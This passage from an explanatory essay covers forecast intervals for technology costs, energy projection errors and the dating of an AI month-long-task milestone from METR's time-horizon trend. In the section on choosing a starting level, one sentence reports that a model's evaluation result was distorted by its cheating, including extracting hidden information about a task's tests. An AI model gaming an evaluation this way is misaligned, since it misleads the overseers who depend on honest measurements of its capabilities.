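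| Bertalanffy–Richards S-curve | Yearly adoption, plus a prior from mature technologies | Wagenvoort and colleagues: 120 mature technologies, starting from 5% to 50% of the ceiling | Adoption in a market that will fill up, or production figures for Wright's law |
| Faster-than-exponential curve | Many decades of performance records | Nagy and colleagues: fits to six computing measures, with no replayed forecasts | A second scenario for a series with a clearly shrinking doubling time |

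## Checking the intervals against what happened

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make their formula match replayed errors, so the replays can't independently test the interval width. A harder test is a forecast published before anyone knew the outcome. Few such tests exist for technology costs. Energy forecasting has a longer record, because government agencies have published projections every year for decades and kept the old ones.

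### Coverage, sharpness and the number of outcomes

Coverage by itself is easy to achieve. A 95% interval for the cost of solar modules that ran from a tenth of a cent to $1,000 per watt would always contain the actual cost, but it would be useless for planning. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, therefore judge forecasts on both calibration and sharpness. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, and coverage tests this for one interval at a time. A forecast is sharp if its intervals are narrow, but this counts in its favour only if it is also calibrated. For costs, a convenient measure of sharpness is the top of the interval divided by the bottom.

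A single outcome provides very little evidence about coverage. The table shows how often a forecaster whose 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes would get through a test with no misses, if the outcomes are independent.

| Outcomes checked | Chance of no miss if true coverage is 95% | Chance of no miss if true coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
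| 20 | 36% | 1% |

It takes 10 or 20 independent outcomes to detect this much overconfidence. The costs of 10 technologies from one industry in one year are not 10 independent outcomes, because the same events can affect all of them.

When outcomes are scarce, it helps to use more of the information in each one than coverage does, since a narrow miss lowers coverage as much as a huge one. Kaack and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast distribution, minus half the average distance between two random draws from that distribution. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the score is the size of the error.

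| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 100 | Score if the outcome is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with no range | 0 | 30 |
| 90, 100 or 110, equally likely | 2.2 | 25.6 |
| Normal distribution, mean 100, standard deviation 20 | 4.7 | 19.9 |

The wide forecast scores slightly worse than the narrow one when the central forecast is right and much better when the central forecast is badly wrong. It therefore scores better on average only if such large misses happen often enough. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, so it can rank methods but can't show that any of them is calibrated.

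### The solar forecast, eleven years on

Farmer and Lafond's 2013 forecast for solar modules gives a median of $0.27 per watt for 2024, in 2013 dollars. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the log error is 0.77 and the 95% interval is $0.06 to $1.24, a ratio of about 21. With θ = 0, the interval is $0.09 to $0.84, a ratio of 9.5.

Module prices in 2024 depended heavily on where the buyer was. Chinese factories, which were making far more than they could sell, charged roughly $0.10 a watt, while US buyers behind tariffs paid something like $0.30. These are approximate market prices, not an official yearly average, so they give only a range for the outcome. US consumer prices rose by about 35% from 2013 to 2024, which makes the two prices about $0.07 and $0.22 in 2013 dollars.

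| Price in 2024, in dollars of that year | In 2013 dollars | Chance of a price this low or lower, θ = 0.63 | The same, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.07 | 5% | 1% |
| $0.15 | $0.11 | 12% | 6% |
| $0.20 | $0.15 | 21% | 14% |
| $0.30 | $0.22 | 40% | 36% |
| $0.40 | $0.30 | 54% | 56% |

Both market prices are below the median, so modules got cheaper faster than the trend implied. The decline averaged about 11% a year at the US price, close to the forecast, and about 20% a year at the Chinese price. The interval with θ = 0.63 contains both prices, but the one with θ = 0 misses the Chinese price.

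This is weak evidence for θ = 0.63, because almost any plausible history would have passed. Module prices would have had to fall by more than 21% a year for 11 years to end up below the interval, or rise to end up above it. The choice of price also matters more than the choice of θ. Farmer and Lafond's $0.82 is one figure for a product that sold at several prices, and a fair score needs a 2024 figure that covers the same mix of markets. Checking every year from 2014 to 2024 wouldn't add much evidence, since each year's error includes all of the earlier shocks.

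### How wrong the stated ranges in energy projections were

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes yearly projections for the US energy system in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) compared past projections with what happened in more than 170 sectors that produce or consume energy. It found that a normal distribution badly underestimates how often extreme errors occur. Triangular distributions, which some analysts draw between a low and a high scenario, did even worse because they give no probability to anything outside that range.

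Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, describes the calculation. It used projections for 1990 from the outlooks of 1983, 1985 and 1987, which cover 182, 185 and 177 sectors. Each projection has a low, a reference and a high value. The low and high values have no stated probability, so Shlyakhter assumed that the range between them was meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, as a range of one standard deviation on each side would. The error of each projection is then

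x = (actual − reference) ÷ (half the width of the range)

If the ranges were right and the errors normal, about a third of the values of x would exceed 1 in magnitude, and fewer than one in a million would exceed 5. The actual distribution had a much fatter tail, which fell off roughly exponentially.

Shlyakhter explains the fat tail by assuming that each stated range is too narrow by its own unknown factor. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If t were always 1, x would follow a normal distribution. Shlyakhter lets t vary from case to case, never below 1, with a spread set by a parameter u. Mixing normal distributions of different widths produces the fat tail. The Student t distribution in Farmer and Lafond's formula arises similarly, because an estimate of volatility from a short record is sometimes too small. Their estimate can also be too large, whereas Shlyakhter's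 model assumes that forecasters are never underconfident.

The energy projections fit a u of about 3. For that value, the model implies that a 68% interval contains about 30% of outcomes, that a 95% interval contains about half, and that roughly 15% of outcomes are more than five stated standard deviations away. The actual record was worse, because Shlyakhter left out 47, 50 and 47 cases from the three outlooks, about a quarter of each set, because their errors were too extreme to count as ordinary uncertainty about the model's inputs. A forecaster who used the fitted curve would still be unprepared for errors of that kind.

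The 1987 projections had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 projections, as expected for a shorter forecast, but their ranges were also narrower, so surprises were about equally common. Projected totals for large parts of the economy were no more reliable, relative to their ranges, than projections for single sectors. This suggests that the errors in individual sectors were not independent, since independent errors would partly cancel in a total.

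The EIA never promised 68% coverage, so that figure is an assumption. But a higher figure would make the ranges look even worse, and a much lower one would mean that the EIA never meant its published range to contain most outcomes.

### Intervals built from the EIA's own errors

Kaack and colleagues tested intervals whose width came from the outlook's past errors instead of its published scenarios. They used 18 quantities, including fuel prices, electricity sales and oil production, from the outlooks of 1982 to 2016. They built the first intervals from errors from before 2003 and tested the method on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009 because its scenarios did not match its revised reference case.

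They compared four ways of putting a distribution around the EIA's reference projection, with a separate distribution for each forecast horizon:

| Method | Source of the width | Centre | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw past errors (Williams and Goodman's method) | All past errors, as they fell | Reference projection, shifted by the median past error | 2 |
| Centred past errors | The same errors | Reference projection | 4 |
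| Normal distribution from past errors | Their standard deviation | Reference projection | 9 |
| Normal distribution from past changes | Standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself over the same number of years | Reference projection | 3 |

The normal distribution from past errors was best or second best for 14 of the 18 quantities, and it beat the scenarios for all of them. The scenarios were easy to beat, since on average the range from the lowest to the highest contained only 13.7% of the outcomes two to nine years ahead. A reader who took that range as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong about six times in seven. Kaack and colleagues point out that the EIA does not intend the range to have any particular coverage. Each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions, such as the oil price or economic growth, so the range leaves out cases in which several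 assumptions fail together.

The success of the normal distribution is consistent with Shlyakhter's results because the two studies scaled the errors differently. Shlyakhter divided them by ranges that forecasters had chosen, and those ranges were too narrow by widely varying amounts. Kaack and colleagues measured the errors directly, separated them by quantity and forecast horizon, and took logarithms for prices. Much of the fat tail disappears once the width is roughly right for each case. Kaack and colleagues' tests could not rule out a normal distribution for most of the quantities, although tests on such small samples rarely detect a moderately fat tail. Unlike a collection of 20 or 30 past errors, a normal curve also allows for an error worse than any on record.

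The standard deviations they publish show how much the right width depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price (log error) | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Natural gas price (log error) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Electricity price (log error) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Oil production (relative error) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Electricity sales (relative error) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

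At ten years, a 95% interval extends by a factor of about 6.6 either way for the oil price and by about 16% for electricity sales. The EIA's errors at ten years are about three to six times those at one year, compared with the 3.6 to 4.9 times that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for a record of 33 changes. The errors grow at a similar pace to those of a random walk, even though the EIA uses a large model of the energy system.

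Simple methods did surprisingly well as central forecasts too. A forecast that held each quantity at its latest value beat the EIA's reference projection for ten of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes in trend during that decade, and it might not happen again. A straight line through the last seven years beat the EIA significantly for eight quantities, but they chose seven years because it worked best on the test data, which a forecaster in 2003 would not have had.

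For someone forecasting a new technology, the most useful comparison is between the two normal distributions, because one needs a long record of past forecasts and the other needs only the history of the quantity. They ranked first and second for seven quantities, mostly oil and gas, with scores that differed by 0.2% to 2.3%. This is decent evidence that volatility can substitute for a forecasting record when none exists, as it does in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Volatility worked less well for coal prices, which the EIA overestimated for years and then underestimated for years.

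The test has 11 forecasts per quantity at short range and only five at nine years, and the same few events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, affect many of them. The significance tests treat the forecasts as independent, so they overstate confidence in the results. Kaack and colleagues also ranked the methods by score and did not publish how often a 95% interval contained the outcome. Their results show that past errors give a much better width than scenarios do, but not that 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time.

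They recommended that the EIA publish the standard deviation of its errors, and the EIA now does so for each forecast horizon. For energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, it is about 7% at five years, 12% at ten years and 16% at 15 years.

### Experts against models

Many cost forecasts come from asking experts, particularly for technologies with little history. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that expert forecasts are often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the stated range too often.

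*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks expert and model forecasts against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost records. The model forecasts were probabilistic, made as of various past years using Wright's law and Moore's law. Their ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', despite the experts' worse record. This is a good reason not to narrow a model's interval because a panel of experts feels sure.

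The models were not well calibrated either. Every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, and Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A rule that extends the past rate of change can't predict a change in policy, and its interval can allow for one only if the past errors include some as large as the error that change would cause.

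This is weaker evidence against the models if the six technologies' errors are correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, six outcomes carry about as much information on the average error as 1.7 independent ones. One wave of subsidies could then produce six misses in the same direction, which would be fairly ordinary for a forecaster with well-calibrated 95% intervals but would look like a systematic bias in the method. Meng and colleagues call for further work on correlations between technologies, and the 2019 results alone aren't enough to tell bad luck from bias.

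Experts still have a role. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a climate research centre's summary of the study, notes that they are often the only source for an emerging technology, because nobody has collected data yet. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a different use of experts, by Sievert and colleagues in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, then used the ratings to choose a range of learning rates from older technologies. For concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. These technologies were already well known, so the results don't show how well the method works for one whose costs nobody has observed. Still, it is sensible to have experts help choose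 the reference class and to set the width from that class's record.

### From errors in unit cost to the cost of an energy system

An interval for one technology is often an input to a larger estimate. Way and colleagues (2022) made probabilistic cost forecasts for energy technologies and used them to estimate the cost of the whole energy system under three scenarios. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting the benefits of avoiding climate damage.

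The error in a sum like this depends on whether the errors for the individual technologies cancel. Suppose a system spends $1 trillion on each of four technologies, and each cost has a standard error of 50%. If the errors are independent, the total of $4 trillion has a standard error of $1 trillion, or 25%. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard error is $2 trillion, or 50%, and adding more technologies with the same percentage error doesn't reduce that percentage. The one-sided results for 2019 suggest that the errors for energy technologies are at least partly correlated, so assuming independence would understate the error in the total.

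Scenarios also differ in how much of each technology they buy. Under Wright's law, a rapid transition has the lowest expected unit costs because it makes the most solar modules and batteries, but by the error formula it also has the widest intervals. Its cost advantage therefore depends on production causing costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues warn the data do not establish. A planner could test how much this matters by forecasting costs with Moore's law, under which the pace of building has no effect on them, and checking whether the rapid scenario is still cheaper.

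Forecasts of green technology costs have tended to be too high, and *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections are still too pessimistic about solar modules and batteries. If that continues, the savings will be larger than estimated. But an energy transition takes decades, and Farmer and Lafond's replayed forecasts tended to overestimate progress beyond 11 years, so the savings could also be smaller.

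### Which side the misses fall on

The EIA's record is evidence against correcting a bias like this by moving the whole interval. Kaack and colleagues shifted each projection by its median past error, and the shifted projection was worse than the original for 16 of the 18 quantities. The size of past errors was a good guide to the size of future ones, but past bias was almost no help in predicting future bias.

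The reason is probably that misses on one side come from events that last for some years and then stop. A forecast made just before such an event can miss widely. Berkeley Lab recounts that in 1972 the US Department of the Interior extrapolated two decades of 3.6% annual growth in energy use and forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but actual use was 105. The log error was −0.65. The oil embargo came one year after the forecast.

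The interval from Farmer and Lafond's formula would have contained that outcome only if energy use had been volatile enough beforehand. With 20 past changes, a forecast 28 years ahead and θ = 0.63, the 95% interval reaches a log error of 0.65 when yearly volatility is about 0.03. If energy use had grown very smoothly, the interval would have been narrower, and the forecaster would have been most confident just before the trend broke. Volatility estimated from a quiet period is therefore the weakest part of the calculation. A sensible check is to compare it with the volatility of similar series over a longer, rougher period and use the larger of the two.

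## Converting an error in level into a range of dates

A milestone forecast gives a range of dates on which a technology might reach a given level, whereas the error formula gives a range of levels on a fixed date. Farmer and Lafond, for example, compare solar modules with an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013. The formula gives the chance that solar modules will be cheaper than the competitor in 2030, but not the year they will first become cheaper or how uncertain that year is.

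### First-passage dates

The first-passage date is the date when a series first reaches its target. The series may not stay there. For example, a price can fall below a target and then rise above it again.

Let d be the log distance to the target, which is 1.10 for a threefold fall in cost. Let μ be the yearly rate of improvement, written as a positive number, and K the volatility. Suppose the forecaster knows the drift exactly and the shocks are independent and arrive continuously. By a standard result in probability, the waiting time T then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution:

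density of T = d / (K√(2πT³)) × e^(−(d − μT)² / (2K²T))

mean of T = d/μ

variance of T = dK²/μ³

For solar modules, with μ = 0.10 and K = 0.15, the mean is 11 years and the variance is 1.10 × 0.0225 / 0.001, or about 25, so the standard deviation is about five years. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 5.7 to 17.5 years after 2013, or from 2018 to 2030.

A quicker way to get the standard deviation of the arrival date is to divide the standard deviation of the log cost by the drift. After 11 years, the log cost has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √11, or 0.50, and dividing by the drift of 0.10 gives 5.0 years. The two methods agree exactly, because K√(d/μ) divided by μ is the square root of dK²/μ³. But the distribution of arrival dates has a long late tail, which the division misses because it treats early and late arrival as symmetric. Shocks stop mattering once a series that runs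 ahead of the trend reaches the target, while a series that falls behind can receive more bad shocks as it catches up.

The division also leaves out error in the drift, which lengthens the tail further. If the true drift is 50% higher than the estimate, an 11-year wait shrinks to about seven years. If it is 50% lower, the wait grows to 22 years, a change three times as large.

### The trend date for month-long AI tasks

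Kwa and colleagues set their milestone at a task time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. They took the idea partly from Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI system better than most knowledgeable people given a month would exceed human performance at work such as writing large software applications and founding startups. They also reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system at that level might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does.

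The starting level is harder to choose, because METR's measurements became much less precise during 2026. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carries a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite of tasks. The June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor starting point because it depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden information about a task's tests (METR, 2026).

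Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a better starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its task time horizon as about 12 hours. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) should eventually allow a newer starting point. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The method is the same from any starting level, and each doubling above 12 hours shortens the remaining wait by one doubling time.

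For the slope, METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The trend date then takes three steps:

1. The log distance is d = ln(167/12) = 2.63, or 3.8 doublings.
2. The drift is μ = 0.693 × 365/131 = 1.93 a year, which multiplies the task time horizon by about seven each year.
3. The wait is 2.63/1.93 = 1.36 years, which puts the trend date in June 2027.

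A doubling time of 107 days gives a wait of 1.1 years, and 161 days gives 1.7 years. Uncertainty about the slope therefore gives a range from March to October 2027.

That range is far too narrow. The new trend date is about two years earlier than the mid-2029 date that Kwa and colleagues got from the trend since 2019, and it falls outside their 80% interval. They also made a second forecast from the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven models. The choice of which period to fit therefore changed the date by more than any uncertainty within the fit.

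The starting level also matters more than the slope. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the model completes most of the tasks in it. With the drift held at 1.93, the wait is 1.8 years from a start of 5.3 hours and 0.5 years from a start of 66 hours.

Errors in the human times shift the level too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the readings by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by about five months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the date by about seven weeks at most.

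Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the reading for any one model, because a sample with unusually easy tasks raises the readings of all models together. This helps a forecaster who wants only the growth rate, but a forecast date also depends on the level, because the target is a fixed number of hours and an error in the level changes the distance to it.

### Borrowing a volatility from past technologies

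The inverse Gaussian needs a value for K, and the AI record is too short to estimate one. A forecaster can instead estimate K from Farmer and Lafond's data in three simple ways. The first two multiply AI's drift by the ratio of volatility to drift for either transistors (0.48) or DNA sequencing (0.99). The third puts AI's drift into the straight-line relation between drift and volatility for all 53 technologies.

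| Source of the volatility | Calculation | K for AI | Standard deviation of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.48 × 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.6 years |
| Fitted relation | 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.99 × 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.2 years |

Even at the smallest volatility, the standard deviation is as large as the whole slope-only range. In the bottom row, a typical date error is nearly as long as the wait.

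Dividing the error in level by the drift is inadequate here. With the fitted relation, it would give a symmetric 95% interval of 1.36 ± 1.76 years, which would begin about five months before the forecast was made. The inverse Gaussian's 95% range is 0.4 to 3.7 years.

All three values also lie beyond the data that produced them. AI's drift is 2.3 times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the collection. At AI's drift, the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted gives K = 1.49, while the curve they also fitted gives K = 0.81. The two fits are close together where most of the technologies are. The reported standard error of the line's slope, 0.04, would suggest that K for AI is known to within about 0.15, but it doesn't account for the choice between the line and the curve.

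These volatilities give a much wider range than one specialist's forecast did. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest task time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. That range implies a volatility of about 0.58 if the forecast looked one year ahead. The fitted relation would have given a range of about 7 to 84 hours around the same median. By 5 March, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecasts felt much too conservative. One early surprise can't show which width was right, but it is a reason not to start from the narrower range.

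### Adding error in the drift

The standard deviations in the table assume that the drift of 1.93 is exact. If the yearly changes follow a random walk, the average of three yearly changes has a standard error of K/√3, which is 0.54, 0.86 or 1.10 for the three volatilities. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to a standard error of only about 0.20, because resampling doesn't measure how different the last three years might have been.

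A forecaster can include this error by averaging the inverse Gaussian over a normal distribution of possible drifts. The average has a known formula, so no simulation is necessary. The date then has no mean or standard deviation, because some possible drifts are so close to zero that the wait is enormous, and with a drift below zero the series may never reach the target. The chance of a true drift at or below zero is about 1% with the fitted relation and 4% with the DNA sequencing ratio. Percentiles can still be calculated, so the next table gives 80% ranges, in years after February 2026.

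| Source of the volatility | Drift known | With drift error | With drift error and full carry-over (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.8 to 2.1 | 0.7 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Fitted relation | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.4 | 0.3 to 4.6 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0.4 to 4.3 | 0.3 to 5.9 |

Drift error hardly changes the early end of the range, but it adds between five months and a year and a half to the late end. With the fitted relation, the 80% range runs from August 2026 to mid-2029, about five times as wide as the 95% range from the slope alone.

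The last column multiplies each volatility by 1.38, the long-range effect of θ = 0.63 in the error formula. This is an upper estimate because the delayed part of a shock arrives a year later. In the full formula, θ raises the standard deviation of the level by only about 7% for a forecast 1.4 years ahead and about 20% at three years. The third column is therefore more sensible for the early end of the range, and the late end probably lies between the two columns.

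Some of the early dates in the range have already passed. With the fitted relation and drift error, about 31% of the probability falls before late November 2026, and the median date is March 2027. If METR's longer tasks show that no system had reached 167 hours by late November, the forecaster should drop that 31% and rescale the rest, which moves the median to August 2027. If the same measurements also give a reliable current level, restarting the calculation from that level is better.

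### Three yearly changes and a yearly θ

AI's own record would be the ideal source for K, but the trend since 2023 provides only about three yearly changes. If those changes are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for K runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with every volatility in the table. With three changes, the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula is also infinite.

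Using the trend since 2019 would double the number of changes, but it would mix the slower early period with the faster recent one. The speedup would then appear in the estimate as volatility, and the lower average drift would move the central date later.

Three years contain 12 quarters, but θ = 0.63 can't be applied directly to quarterly data because it describes how much of one year's shock carries over into the next year. If 63% of each quarter's shock carried over into the next quarter, the correlation between successive yearly changes would be only about 0.07, compared with 0.45 in Farmer and Lafond's model with θ = 0.63.

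The mistake can make the standard deviation of the level too large or too small. For the same yearly K and a forecast 1.4 years ahead, if the forecaster splits the yearly variance into four equal quarters and then applies θ = 0.63 to them, the standard deviation is about 22% larger than with yearly steps. If the forecaster allows for the carry-over when splitting the variance, it is about 6% smaller.

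Yearly averaging, one of the causes of θ in the cost data, is also missing here because each task time horizon belongs to one model on one release date. Measurement error has the opposite effect from averaging and makes successive changes negatively correlated. If one quarter's reading is too high by chance, the change into that quarter is too large and the change out of it is too small.

The error in measuring a model's time horizon can exceed a quarter's progress. At a drift of 1.93 a year, the logarithm of the task time horizon should rise by about 0.48 in three months. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.64 on the same log scale. Part of this error is common to all models and cancels when a forecaster compares two of them, but the rest would appear as volatility. A quarterly estimate of K would therefore include measurement error as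 well as the unpredictability of AI progress.

A sounder approach is to keep yearly steps, borrow K, and show the answer for several values of K. This gives several intervals instead of one, but it avoids implying that 12 noisy quarters are enough data to settle the question.

### A record that never falls

Most charts of AI progress show the frontier, meaning the best result so far. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots METR's estimates as a running maximum over 26 models, so the line stays flat when a new model scores lower than an earlier one. Cost curves, by contrast, can rise, and some of the volatility in transistor and solar module costs comes from years when they did.

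The running record is the right series for forecasting the date, because the milestone arrives when the first model reaches 167 hours, whatever later models do. The random walk is a problem because it can fall, while the record can't. It falls in about one year in ten with the fitted volatility, and in about one year in six with the DNA sequencing ratio.

A running record cannot fall, which changes the date distribution. With the fitted volatility and a known drift, the inverse Gaussian gives a 62% chance that the series reaches the target by the trend date in June 2027, but the chance that it is above the target on that date is only 50%. The other 12 percentage points come from histories in which the series reaches the target early and then falls back below it.

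A simple alternative is a process in which each period's gain is random but never negative. If the gains follow a gamma distribution with the same yearly mean and standard deviation as before, the distribution of dates moves later:

| Model, with K = 1.49 and a known drift | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Gains that are never negative | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |

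The median moves by about five months, nearly the width of the whole slope-only range. The gamma process is not obviously the right model, since nobody has used it to replay forecasts on a collection of technologies. But using it shows that the early half of the range depends on an assumption that doesn't fit the data.

The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too high, because errors that raise a measurement make it more likely to set the record. A model whose true task time horizon is 100 hours could be measured at 167 hours, and the milestone would then appear to arrive early. Gaps in testing have the opposite effect, because the measured date will be late if the first model to pass the target is not tested. METR warns against treating its reports as a complete account of the most capable models, and its tracker had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when METR added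 its May entry.

The scale of the series is another problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rises with human time between about two and 30 minutes. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the task length by ten.

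GPT-4, released in 2023, had a task time horizon of about four minutes in METR's data. Going from four to 30 minutes covers nearly 40% of the log distance to 12 hours, so a drift measured since 2023 includes a large stretch that was unusually easy to cross. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that outside that stretch, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A forecaster could therefore fit only the models above 30 minutes, which are on the same part of the scale as the target. But that leaves fewer than three yearly changes, which increases the error in the drift again.

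## Deciding whether AI milestone intervals should take this width

With a volatility borrowed from past technologies, the 80% range for an AI system with a task time horizon of 167 hours runs from August 2026 to mid-2029. Uncertainty about the slope alone gives a range of about seven months in 2027. A forecaster who prefers the wider range is relying on three premises:

1. AI capabilities improve much as past technologies did, so forecasts of them should miss by similar amounts relative to the speed of progress.
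2. The past misses include cases where a trend changed, so their spread already allows for changes in the AI trend.
3. AI's own record is too short to show how far forecasts of it miss.

The third premise is the easiest to accept, because there are only about three yearly changes since 2023 and six since 2019. But it implies only that the width has to come from something other than these changes. A forecaster could use personal judgement, or a model of computing power and research effort, instead of past technologies. The first two premises are needed to show that past technologies are a better source.

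### Whether AI progress resembles a falling cost

Exponential growth, the pattern Moore's law assumes, closely fits the AI task time horizon. Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm, whichever version of their data and method they use. But the line was fitted to the same 12 models it is judged on, so the close fit is weak evidence about forecast errors.

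The measures are less alike. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and a tonne of a chemical is the same quantity in every year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the task time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a set of tasks and on how long people take to do them.

An error in those human times can change the trend if it is larger at one end of the scale than at the other. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with people's estimates of how long each would take to fix. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates were too low for the easy issues. When they paid people to fix four issues labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy issues makes the weaker, earlier models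 look worse than they were, so progress looks faster.

Stretching the scale uniformly would not change the distribution of arrival dates, which depends on two ratios, the distance to the target divided by the drift and the volatility divided by the drift. Doubling every logarithmic step, for example, would double the distance, drift and volatility, leaving both ratios the same. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation would still hold almost exactly, because it is close to a fixed ratio of 0.76 between volatility and drift.

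A bend in the scale is more serious, and nobody knows whether the scale bends before 167 hours. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to keep the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Suppose each doubling of task length above 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as the doublings just below. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the date when the trend reaches 167 hours then moves from June 2027 to about May 2028. If each doubling adds half as much difficulty, the date moves to January 2027.

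Nguyen and Fithian also give a reason to take the trend itself seriously. Their model estimates an ability score for each AI system without converting it to human time. After a linear rescaling, these scores match METR's published series almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so the steady growth doesn't seem to be an artefact of the conversion. The 167-hour target does depend on the conversion, however, and no one has measured the conversion at that length.

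Unlike a cost curve, the task time horizon can also become infinite. This would happen if an AI system could complete half of all tasks that experts can do, however long. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if such systems ever exist, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential. An error formula that assumes constant drift can't describe such a trend, although this limitation matters less for a target fewer than four doublings away.

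These differences make it hard to argue that AI should be easier to forecast than memory chips or DNA sequencing, but they are weaker evidence of how much harder it is. The first premise therefore supports a rough estimate of error size, which is better used as a minimum interval width than as an exact one.

### Slower growth in computing power

The second premise holds only if past forecasts missed by about as much as AI forecasts would miss after a change in AI progress. One possible change is a slowdown in compute, the computing power that companies use to train and test AI systems.

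Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to the task time horizon. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A system's task time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve because companies spend compute on experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find.
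3. Compute and the task time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.
4. It follows that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, growth in the task time horizon halves too.

This is very similar to Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production, and has the same weakness. Two series that both grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes by the same methods. A single slope between log compute and log task time horizon accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

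They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, a one-month task time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The 80% milestone is delayed longer because it is further away, so more of the remaining progress happens at the slower rate.

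For the 50% milestone, this result depends on the older, slower trend. On METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, the trend date is June 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Kwa and colleagues report that the 80% task time horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% one, so at that pace the 80% milestone would come nine to 11 months later, in the spring of 2028. A small delay could then push it into the slowdown.

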